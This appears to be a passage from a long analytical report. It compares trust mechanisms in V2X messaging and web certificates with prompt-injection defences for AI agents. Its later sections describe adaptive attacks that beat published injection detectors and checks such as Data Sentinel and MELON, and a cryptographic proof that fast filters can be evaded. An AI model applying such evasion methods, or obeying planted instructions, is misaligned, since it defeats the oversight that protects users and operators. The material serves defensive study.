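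An insider who knows the checks can evade them much better than the simulated attackers did. Park, Park and Jeon reported in *Adversarial Attacks on Plausibility Checks in V2X Security* (2025) that 99.8% of messages altered by an attacker with a valid certificate passed the plausibility checks in simulated data. The share of attacks caught by one detector fell from 98.7% to 42.2%. The checks were strict enough that, before any of these alterations, they had rejected about 79% of the honest messages, partly because the simulated cars changed speed more abruptly than real ones do.

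### One false alarm every two seconds

Even a false alarm rate of 0.05% is high for a car in heavy traffic. Suppose a car has 100 neighbours that each send ten messages a second. If the detector judged every message separately and wrongly flagged 0.05% of them, the result would be

100 × 10 × 0.0005 = 0.5 false alarms a second,

or one every two seconds. The published rate is not a rate per message, though. *VeMisNet* classifies samples, each of which is a sequence of ten steps. If a car judged a new sequence whenever a message arrived, it would still make 1,000 judgements a second and raise a false alarm every two seconds. If it waited for ten new messages from each neighbour, it would make 100 judgements a second and raise one every 20 seconds.

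Ignoring one routine message does little harm, because the same car will send another a tenth of a second later. The receiver could also wait for two alarms in a row about the same car. That would reduce the false alarms in the first case from one every two seconds to about one an hour if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't. A driver who swerves or brakes violently may look abnormal in message after message, and those are the messages that other cars most need to receive. Medam's main complaint about existing systems is that they neglect this trade-off. His proposed design sends doubtful messages to a roadside computer that can compare reports from several cars, rather than dropping them at once. He gives no test results for it.

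False alarms are a bigger problem if cars report each one to the misbehaviour authority. If 300 million cars each drove for an hour a day in such traffic and reported one false alarm every two seconds, the authority would receive 540 billion mistaken reports a day. Cars would have to filter the alarms heavily before reporting any.

Attackers can also abuse the reporting system. 5GAA warns of *slander*, in which an attacker files false complaints about a car that sends accurate messages to get its certificates revoked. An attacker with many certificates could make the complaints appear to come from independent witnesses. The authority could discourage this by holding reporters accountable, but it would have to learn more about who they are, which might make honest drivers reluctant to report.

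### V2X on the road in 2026

China is moving towards compulsory V2X equipment. RFID世界网's *C-V2X强制国标要来了* (2026), a trade-press article from October, cites an unnamed industry source as saying that officials have begun work on a mandatory standard for vehicles, with dozens of organisations taking part. In July, the transport ministry published a separate draft standard for comment, which would require V2X units in all new commercial coaches, lorries and tractor-trailers 25 months after it takes effect. Several large carmakers, including BYD and SAIC, already fit the equipment as standard on some models.

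As more cars join, more depends on the organisations that issue the certificates. *All Cars Are Broadcasting* (Misell, 2026), a conference talk given in November, examined the public key infrastructure behind C-ITS, a family of vehicle-to-everything (V2X) standards. According to a summary of the talk, *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard* (Laskov, 2026), a car may broadcast up to ten times a second, or 864,000 times a day. The summary also reports that the security architecture is adequate but its implementation has problems, and that the weakest part is the organisations responsible for establishing trust.

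In the design by Brecht and colleagues, a group of *electors* can vote to remove a root authority and approve a new one, and cars accept the result without a visit to the workshop. With 2*n* + 1 electors, the system can survive the loss of *n* of them at once. A vote would help after the theft of a root key, but it would help less with an authority that routinely gives certificates to devices it hasn't checked properly, because the electors would first have to find out.

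There is much less evidence on how well misbehaviour reporting works in practice. In 2018 Brecht and colleagues had not fully settled what a report should contain, and four years later 5GAA was still setting out policy questions about detection, reporting and what to do with offenders. All the detection results above come from simulations, as do most in the field, according to *VeMisNet*, so they can't show how often a real authority would revoke the wrong car's certificates.

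### What prose lacks

For an AI system that reads documents, the closest parallel to the insider is a trusted publisher whose signature is valid but whose text is false or hostile. The V2X designers responded to insiders by keeping the certificates and adding checks on message content. Raya and colleagues treat the sender's identity as one input among several and rate a sender separately for each kind of claim. Both practices would suit text too.

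Counting independent reports is harder to apply outside V2X. A V2X attacker gets a limited number of certificates per car, and cars are expensive. Accounts on a review site cost almost nothing, and a website certificate requires only control of a domain. A platform could limit each person to one account by checking identity documents, but its users would lose some of the privacy that V2X was carefully designed to protect. Anyone issuing credentials to AI agents would also have to decide how many one operator may hold.

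The checks against physics hardly transfer to written text such as product reviews. A basic safety message has a few fields with known units, and the laws of motion connect them. A car can't be in two places at once, and it can't stop from motorway speed in a metre. Nothing comparable limits what a reviewer can write about a vacuum cleaner, so software has to look for outside evidence, and for many claims there is none.

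Drivers also find out sooner whether a message was true. A car that receives a warning about ice on a bridge will reach the bridge within minutes, and can then mark the sender as right or wrong. Someone who buys a different vacuum cleaner because a false review called the first one unsafe may never learn that it was safe, so the detector gets no correction.

Finally, a false safety message can only misstate a fact that the receiving software is designed to use. This can be dangerous if it makes a car brake unnecessarily, but the speed field can't hold a request to unlock the doors. A language model accepts text about anything, including orders, and a text can still contain an order when all its factual claims are true.

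## What website certificates vouch for, and how they reached the whole web

Nearly every website has a certificate, while most cars don't yet broadcast signed messages. The web therefore provides a much longer record of how a source check works once almost everyone, including criminals, can pass it.

### From a browser's list to a shop's certificate

Suppose someone opens the website of a shop that sells vacuum cleaners. If the address begins with "https", the browser uses TLS, a protocol that encrypts the connection and checks which site is at the other end. The check works like this:

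1. The maker of the browser or operating system has already installed a *root store*, its list of trusted certificate authorities.
2. The shop's server sends a certificate containing the shop's domain name and public key. It usually sends a second certificate too, because the authorities in the root store keep their most important keys offline and let *intermediate* authorities sign certificates for websites.
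3. Like a car checking a safety message, the browser follows the chain of signatures up to a root in its store. It also checks that the domain name matches the address and that no certificate has expired.
4. The server proves that it holds the private key that belongs to the certificate, and the encrypted connection begins.

To get its certificate, the shop had to pass *domain validation*, a test of whether the applicant controls the domain name. Typically the authority issues a random code, the applicant places it on the website or in the domain's public records, and the authority's software checks that it is there. The test takes seconds and needs no staff.

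A domain-validated certificate asserts that a key belongs to a domain and "says nothing else about a site's content or who runs it", wrote Josh Aas (2015) in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*. Aas runs the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, an authority that has issued free certificates since 2015. A swindler who registers a misspelt version of the shop's name can pass the same test, and the resulting certificate is correct because the key does belong to that domain.

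### The dispute over phishing sites

*Phishing* means luring people to a fake page to steal their passwords or card numbers. Before Let's Encrypt opened, all the major authorities agreed that they should refuse or revoke certificates for malicious sites, including phishing sites, according to The SSL Store's *A Call To Let's Encrypt*. Aas disagreed, arguing that authorities "make poor content watchdogs". An authority doesn't monitor a site's pages, which can change much faster than the authority can issue or revoke a certificate. An otherwise honest site may have one bad page. An attacker refused by one authority can apply to another, so the policy works only as well as the laxest authority enforces it. And once every site needs a certificate, an authority that wrongly refuses one censors the site by taking it offline.

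In reply, one critic, the SSL Store, searched for certificates with "PayPal" in the site's name. The SSL Store resells certificates from commercial authorities, so it competes with Let's Encrypt, which issues them for free. Let's Encrypt had issued 15,270 certificates with "PayPal" in the name between March 2016 and March 2017. Staff checked a random sample of 1,000 by hand and found that 96.7% were for phishing. The SSL Store's *PayPal Phishing Certificates Far More Prevalent Than Previously Thought* counts 461 from all other authorities combined, but some of those authorities did not publish their certificates, so the search may have missed some.

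The SSL Store had asked only for a rule refusing any name that contained the exact word "PayPal". The rule would have required almost no resources and blocked hardly any honest applicants. A similar rule would not have worked for "Apple", which is an ordinary word, or for "Google", which marketing consultants put in their domain names. The SSL Store conceded in its letter that phishers could also have switched to "PayPel". Vincent Lynch, who did the count, acknowledged that Let's Encrypt had broken no rule on issuing certificates (Lynch (2017)).

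The security company Netcraft wanted authorities to go further and score every name for signs of impersonation. Netcraft's *Let's Encrypt and Comodo issue thousands of certificates for phishing* points out that an authority sometimes sees more of a site's name than the registrar, the company that registered the domain. In one example, the authority saw a full name that began with the real address of the bank Wells Fargo, but the registrar saw only the unrelated Chilean domain at the end.

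Netcraft's own figures show how costly such a filter could be. Its software gave a score above 5 out of 10 to 72.5% of the names it had blocked entirely for phishing, and to 7% of names from a random sample of certificates. If one application in 1,000 came from a phisher, and the 7% were nearly all honest, only about 1% of the refusals would be correct:

(0.001 × 0.725) / (0.001 × 0.725 + 0.999 × 0.07) ≈ 0.01.

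Raising the threshold to 7 would catch fewer phishers (49%) and still refuse 4.4% of the random sample. An authority could have its staff review suspicious names instead of refusing them, but then issuing certificates would no longer be free and automatic.

For *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem* (2021), Kim, Cho and colleagues posed as phishers, applied for certificates and then reported them to the authorities that had issued them. The authorities failed to give risky names the extra checks that the industry's rules already called for, and they rarely revoked a certificate after a report. These findings support both the critics' complaint that authorities neglected their duties and Aas's view that a phisher can nearly always find a lenient authority.

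### Phishing pages with certificates

Phishing sites have since become almost as likely to have certificates as ordinary sites. Anderson reported in *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock* that the security company PhishLabs found them on about 5% of phishing sites in late 2016 and 49% two years later. The best recent figure comes from *PhiShark2026*, in which Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026) scanned 33,387 phishing pages between April and August 2026 and obtained certificate data for 95.4% of them. The share was 98.6% for 34,115 pages from ordinary sites. They don't say whether every certificate passed a browser's checks, so the share of pages with valid ones may be a little lower.

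Similarly, the security company Zscaler found that 95.2% of the phishing attempts it saw in 2025 arrived over encrypted connections (Mitchell (2026), *Phishing falls as attackers turn to AI & encryption*). A Danish study found certificates for only 35.4% of phishing domains, but it looked them up in a stored index that also lacked certificates for most of the harmless sites with few visitors (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026), *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*).

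A certificate is therefore almost useless as evidence of honesty. On Çolhak and colleagues' figures, learning that a page has one multiplies the odds that it is phishing by 95.4 / 98.6, or 0.97. Other facts about a source, such as the age of its domain, are much more informative. Among sites with their own domains and known registration dates, 21% of the phishing domains were at most a week old, while 91.5% of the ordinary domains were more than five years old. An operator who used age as a test would still admit old sites that attackers have broken into, and would turn away every honest new site.

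### A separate list of bad sites

Browsers deal with phishing through a separate check. Google Safe Browsing is a list of addresses where Google has found phishing or malicious software. Google compiles it by crawling the web, collecting reports and running detectors on what it finds. When a user tries to open a listed page, the browser shows a warning instead. Microsoft offers a similar service called SmartScreen.

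Safe Browsing combines content inspection with a blocklist. Unlike a certificate, it can apply to a single page. In the first quarter of 2017, Netcraft blocked phishing on more than 47,500 sites with valid certificates, and on about 59% of them Netcraft blocked only part of the site. Revoking those certificates would have disrupted the rest of each site.

Such a list lags behind new threats because someone has to find a bad page before Google can list it. The SSL Store estimated that a few dozen or even a few hundred people could fall for a page in the meantime. The delay also makes the list of little use when a site first applies for a certificate. Let's Encrypt checked Safe Browsing before issuing certificates until January 2019, but Netcraft noted that phishers usually get the certificate first and upload the fake page afterwards. Every Let's Encrypt certificate that Netcraft found on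 a phishing site had passed that check.

### Did certificates spread because they certify so little?

In early 2017 Firefox loaded about 55% of pages over encrypted connections, and today nearly all sites have certificates. One explanation is that certificate authorities vouch for little more than control of a domain. Software can test this without human help, so a nonprofit can issue certificates for free, and a site's owner can renew them without filling in a form. Authorities also don't have to decide whether a newspaper or a political campaign deserves to be online.

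But commercial authorities sold domain-validated certificates for years before Let's Encrypt, while much of the web remained unencrypted, so vouching only for control of a domain was not enough by itself. The price had to fall, and browser makers had to put pressure on site owners. By 2017 Chrome and Firefox were warning people who typed passwords into unencrypted pages, and Chrome now warns before it opens any insecure connection. Domain validation mattered because it made free, automatic certificates possible, and browser makers could hardly have demanded certificates from every site without them.

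*Extended validation* certificates are a partial test of whether a stronger claim could have spread as far. Authorities have sold them since 2007, and check that an applicant is a legally registered organisation before issuing one. Browsers used to show the organisation's name beside the address, often in green. Only a small minority of sites bought one. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc. in Kentucky and got an extended validation certificate for it. The well-known payments company Stripe is registered in another state, so the certificate was accurate but misleading. Google's researchers later found that Chrome users behaved much the same when the browser didn't show the name, and in 2019 Chrome and Firefox removed it from the address bar.

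This is only indirect evidence about certificates for content. Extended validation confirmed a legal identity, not what a site published, and few sites may have bought it simply because it cost money. But certifying content would have taken even more work. A clerk can look up a company in a register once, while someone would have to read a site's pages and keep reading them as they changed. Authorities would also have had to agree on what counts as harmful. Such a certificate probably could not have been free, and browsers probably could not have required it of every site.

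### DigiNotar and the public logs

Even a certificate's narrow claim about a domain is sometimes false. By default, a browser accepts a certificate for any site from any authority in its root store, so one careless or compromised authority endangers every site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Attackers used some of them to intercept Iranian users' connections to Google, as Kim and colleagues recount. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks.

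The attack led to *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs that anyone can add certificates to but nobody can quietly remove them from. Several independent organisations run the logs. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed, timestamped receipt, and many browsers now reject certificates that lack receipts from at least two logs. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, though the logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false one. Outsiders can also use the logs to study the authorities, as The SSL Store did for its PayPal count.

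A certificate log protects people only if someone checks it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare. Millions of devices contact 1.1.1.1 to look up websites' numerical addresses, so an impostor could see which sites people were visiting or send them to false ones. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) quotes Fina's explanation that staff had entered the wrong address during internal tests. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

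The first public report appeared on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate. Fina had already revoked nine of the twelve, some within minutes, but one issued on 24 May had been valid for 100 days. The certificates had been in the public logs, and Cloudflare runs both a log and a service that alerts customers to suspicious certificates. But the alerts did not work for numerical addresses, and Cloudflare had left them turned off for some of its own domains because they produced too many messages to review. Its staff then misjudged the first two outside reports they received.

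Any damage would have been limited because the root stores of Chrome, Apple, Mozilla and Android did not include Fina, though Microsoft's did. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Most software that looks up addresses doesn't require log receipts, so the certificates would have worked even if Fina had never logged them.

### Removing an authority

Browser makers can punish an authority by deleting it from their root stores, which makes its certificates nearly worthless. A sudden deletion would also break every honest site that uses the authority, so browsers can use the logs to phase it out instead. They keep accepting certificates that the authority logged before a certain date and reject any that it logs later. Site owners then have until their current certificates expire to find another authority. Cloudflare reported that Chrome and Mozilla likewise decided they would stop accepting new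 certificates from Entrust, a long-established authority, after November 2024 because they doubted its compliance with security standards.

In a more serious case in October 2026, a researcher told Google that the Indian authority eMudhra had generated eight of its intermediate keys with almost no randomness. Anyone could work out the private keys and forge a certificate for any website, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Google sent Chrome a list of the weak keys to block, and the block took effect without a browser update or restart. Google then removed one of eMudhra's two root certificates.

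Google set a cut-off of 16 November 2026 for the other root, although it had no proof that any further keys were weak. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that eMudhra had not convincingly answered questions about how it handled keys. By then eMudhra had announced that it was leaving the business. An authority can therefore lose its place for failing to show that it is safe, and a handful of browser makers decide what evidence is enough.

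Browser makers can also stop trusting a type of cryptography. Under a plan in Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will begin on 15 March 2027 to reject certificates from authorities whose keys use ECDSA P-256, a common signature method. Visitors to a site still using such a certificate will then see a full-page warning.

### Expiry in place of revocation

Google's list of blocked keys works for emergencies, but revoking ordinary certificates is much less reliable. The authority has to learn of the problem and act, which it doesn't always do within the required time. The revocation then has to reach the browser. If the browser checks each certificate with the authority, pages load more slowly, the authority may learn which sites people visit, and the browser may drop the check if it gets no answer. An expiry date avoids these problems because the browser only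 has to compare the date in the certificate with its clock.

For these reasons, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted in April 2025 to shorten the time certificates stay valid. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities and all four browser makers that voted in favour, with five authorities abstaining and none of the voters against. The table gives the schedule, as set out by DigiCert, and a simple estimate of the benefit. The estimate assumes that a thief steals a site's key at a random moment in the certificate's life and that nobody revokes the certificate, so the thief can use the key for half that life on average.

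| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Average time a thief could use a stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The first reduction is now in force. Let's Encrypt, whose certificates last 90 days, is shortening them faster than the rules require. Its default will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027 (Let's Encrypt, *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027*, 2026), and it plans to reach 45 days by 2028 (Let's Encrypt, *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, 2025).

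The ballot also limits how long an authority may rely on an old test of who controls a domain. Under the previous rules, an authority could issue a 398-day certificate based on a test that was 398 days old. The test could therefore be 796 days old by the time the certificate expired, and the domain might have had a new owner for most of that time. Under the final rules, the test can be at most 10 days old when the authority issues a certificate, and the certificate can last at most 47 days, so the maximum will be 57 days.

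Shorter certificate lifetimes do little to stop phishing. In Çolhak and colleagues' data, 92.8% of the certificates on phishing sites with their own domains were already valid for 91 days or less. A fake login page may only need to stay up for a few hours, and if it lasts longer, its owner can renew the certificate like anyone else.

### What a list of approved reading could borrow

A whitelist for AI systems could copy several of these repairs. Whoever maintains the list could publish a permanent log of which sources they approved, when, and for what purpose. Researchers could then count the bad entries, and publishers could discover impostors listed under their names. Approvals could expire unless software confirmed that the domain still had the same owner, which would help protect against attackers who buy lapsed domains. If several organisations maintained lists, AI developers could stop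 accepting new entries from a careless one while keeping its older entries for a time.

These repairs work well on the web because a false certificate is easy to recognise once someone looks. Cloudflare knew that it had never asked Fina for a certificate, so nobody had to weigh its opinion against Fina's. Suppose instead that a whitelist approves a review site that secretly takes money from a vacuum cleaner manufacturer. Readers can't tell from the log that the approval was a mistake. A rival manufacturer might complain, but it would have the same reason to complain about an honest site that gave its products bad reviews.

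Renewing an approval would also be harder. An authority can repeat its test of a domain every ten days because the test is automated. No comparable test exists for honesty, so whoever renews an approval would have to inspect the site's content again or extend the approval without checking.

A log of approved sites would not record what strangers post on them. An operator could add a shared list, modelled on Safe Browsing, of pages that contain planted instructions, but an agent may read a comment minutes after someone posts it, before anyone has reported it.

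## Can content inspection withstand an attacker who adapts to it?

Chen and colleagues tested their detector on attacks that nobody had rewritten to get past it. An *adaptive attacker* knows which defence is in use and keeps changing the attack until it works.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, researchers run a defence against a stored collection of attacks. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but the attacks are usually older than the defence, and its developers may have trained it on similar ones. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds and tries again.

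*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, in 2026. In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, and revises the best ones. In some tests a language model revised the texts, either by working from a record of earlier attempts (the "search" attack) or by learning from rewards. In others, people revised them. More than 500 people entered a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge.

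The table shows the best result that the researchers report for an automated attack on each defence.

| Approach | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI Detector | Over 90% |
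| | PromptGuard | Over 90% |
| | Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

Fixed tests had made some of these defences look much stronger. The stored attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues also used, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The table doesn't rank the defences, because the researchers tested each one on tasks like those its developers had used. RPO and Circuit Breakers, for instance, are meant to stop *jailbreaks*, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. The figure for Data Sentinel is how accurately the hijacked model did the attacker's task instead of the user's.

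### The detectors and the hidden tests

Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google hasn't published Model Armor's design. To succeed, a text had to get past the detector and mislead the model behind it. The search attack received the detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. Human attackers also did well, with 123 successful attacks even under the strictest setting.

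Many of the successful attacks disguised the attacker's goal as a routine step in an office procedure, much like the request for credentials in Rajagopalan and Rao's example. A stricter threshold would also have flagged more genuine office notes, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Adding a second detector didn't solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

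Data Sentinel and MELON also inspect content, but they do so by testing how a text affects a model. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably interfered with that instruction. The successful attacks on Data Sentinel let the model repeat the key and then redefined its task.

MELON runs the agent twice. The first run uses the user's real request, and the second asks only for a summary of what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the request can't have caused it, so MELON attributes the action to the text the tools returned. The search attack found texts that took effect only in the first run. It succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the design.

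Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, similarly got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants such as Claude Code read each defence's code, found its hidden prompts and unstated assumptions, and wrote attacks tailored to them. This raised success rates by up to 50–60% against Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence called DRIFT. An attacker therefore no longer needs much expertise, and a defence that relies on a secret prompt is vulnerable once someone can read its code. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, and most of these defences, unlike digital signatures, are not secure under that assumption.

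### A hundred attempts at one per cent

Even a defence that rarely fails gives way if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
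| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, an operator who could stop the attacker after five attempts would limit the overall risk to 4.9%. Such limits work against someone who has to log in, but they work less well against prompt injection, because a person who plants comments on web pages doesn't need an account with the agent's operator, and each new page is another attempt. The attacker can also practise in private, by running a downloadable detector at home or by opening an ordinary account with the same agent and having it read test pages.

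Hiding the detector's score slows an attacker's practice. Suppose a text gets through only if the attacker makes the right choice between two wordings in each of ten places. An attacker who learns only "blocked" or "passed" may have to try all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. An attacker who sees a score that improves with every correct choice can change one place at a time and needs at most 11 attempts. Nasr and colleagues likewise say that their own search would be close to random if it received only a yes or no. But attackers can also learn from the agent's behavior. The people in their competition could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and a real attacker can often see whether the agent followed the planted instructions.

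Real attempts aren't independent. In February 2026 Anthropic published tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which the news site VentureBeat summarised. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, ten of them would succeed at least once 86% of the time, and 200 would be practically certain to. In the tests, 200 attempts succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time, probably because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. If attacks always worked in one scenario in five and never in the rest, the success rate would be 20% whether the attacker made one attempt or 200.

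Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Against Data Sentinel, the automated attacker's first proposals all failed, but it then found a few that partly worked and quickly improved them. The formula therefore underestimates the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure, though it overestimates the risk from one who keeps repeating a bad idea.

### A filter that runs faster than its model

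The experiments don't rule out a much better detector. However, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no fast detector can work. The proof covers a filter that reads each prompt before a powerful model does. The filter runs much faster than the model and can be trained by querying it, but can't look inside it. The filter must also let innocent prompts through, since one that refuses everything would be useless.

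The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a way of locking up a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a long calculation. Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed one in 1996 that works by repeated squaring. Choose two large primes, multiply them to get *N*, and ask for the result of squaring a number *x* again and again, *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *N* at each step:

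*x*^(2ᵗ) mod *N*

As far as anyone knows, a person who has only *N* must do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. In a toy version with *N* = 7 × 11 = 77, *x* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver has to square ten times. The maker can instead reduce the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, modulo (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large *t*, the difference between the two methods is enormous.

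The attack then goes roughly like this:

1. A language model chooses each word partly at random. Someone who knows which model wrote a text can work back from the words to the random numbers behind them.
2. The attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle and uses the puzzle in place of the random numbers. The resulting text reads like any innocent prompt.
3. The guarded model recovers the numbers, takes the time to solve the puzzle, and follows the instruction.
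4. The filter can recover the numbers too, but it has to decide before it could solve the puzzle. Until then, the puzzle looks the same as ordinary random numbers, so the filter must either admit the text or refuse innocent texts as well.

The theorem assumes that innocent prompts vary enough to leave room for the puzzle. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. Ball and colleagues also prove that two other attacks defeat even filters with much more computing power than the model, as long as the filters can't break standard cryptography. In the first, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. In the second, the attacker uses the model's public key, and the proof assumes that public-key encryption is secure. Both attacks require a model that cooperates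 with the attacker.

The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is realistic. Operators use small detectors such as BrowseSafe-Guard because they want a check that costs almost nothing to run. A filter as capable as the model would be expensive, and the operator would need some reason to trust it more than the model. In a more ordinary case of the same gap, a small detector that can't read a rare language may miss an instruction that the main model can translate.

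But the theorem shows only that *some* model exists for which filtering fails. The model in the proof solves any puzzle hidden in its prompt and follows the instructions it finds. Nobody has reason to build a shopping agent that does this, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived. They argue, however, that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real thefts, such as the loss of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 2016. This is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't make this attack likely. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often an ordinary attacker, writing ordinary sentences, will get past a detector.

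It also doesn't rule out limiting what text can cause. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result about filters on a model's answers, but note that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. Software can easily check whether a payment goes to an approved account, but not whether a long business plan contains a subtle trap.

### Falling success rates in laboratory tests

Defenders can reply that the models themselves have become much harder to mislead since 2025. Developers publish their tests in *system cards*, reports that accompany a new model. The table gives some results from Anthropic's 2026 cards.

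| Model | Test | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

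The first four rows come from VentureBeat's summary and the last two from Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed the June card. The setting matters at least as much as the model. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded when it was coding, but attacks succeeded in most cases when it operated a graphical interface. The later Opus 4.8 appears to have resisted attacks less well than Opus 4.6 when coding, but the two tests probably used different attacks.

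It also matters whether an attack success rate is measured per attempt or per scenario. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeed, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the attacker succeeds in only 0.41% of scenarios after 200 attempts at each, the model is very robust.

In an outside test, the security company Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute to attack models in 19 scenarios. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the results, the success rate of a single attempt fell from about 18% against Opus 4.6 to 0.1% against Claude Mythos Preview. The rate for Mythos Preview was still close to zero after 100 attempts.

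Progress since then has been uneven. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark, but scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer use. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes the model and its safeguards as less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticises Anthropic for reporting such declines beneath a reassuring headline. The two accounts are compatible if Simula is comparing the model with Mythos Preview.

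According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Sol, released in October 2026, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks by users and 97.13% of indirect attacks through documents (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one indirect attack in 35 therefore succeeded. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German security firm ctsd, gives failure rates in indirect tests of 8.5% for the larger GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. None of these percentages measures how often an attacker would succeed by repeatedly revising a text that had failed.

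A low attack success rate in a developer's own test shows only that the developer's attackers mostly failed. Nasr and colleagues argue that no experiment can show more than this, since a better attacker could always appear. The 12 defences they examined had also passed earlier tests, but those tests used fixed attacks. A test with adaptive attacks and 200 attempts per scenario is much more demanding, and a drop from 18% to 0.1% on the same scenarios is too large to dismiss.

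### Better filters or better models?

Most of the improvement seems to come from the models, not from separate filters. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter, from 78.6% to 57.1%. Switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview cut the success rate for a single attempt by a factor of about 180. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. These comparisons aren't controlled, since the tests differ and each new model changes in many ways at once. To separate the effect of the model from that of the filters, a developer would have to test every model with and without its filters, on the same attacks and with the same number of attempts.

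Tests of Claude Fable 5.1 from September 2026 support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls it the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. In these tests, as in Anthropic's products, a separate classifier could block a request and pass it to the older Opus 4.8. The blogger paddo reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that every successful attack ran on the older model. If so, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself, and the classifier sometimes made the system easier to attack. An operator therefore has to test the whole system, including whatever takes over when a classifier blocks a request. The results don't show that injection detectors do harm, because many of Fable's classifiers look for dangerous uses of biology or hacking. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos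 5.2* (2026).

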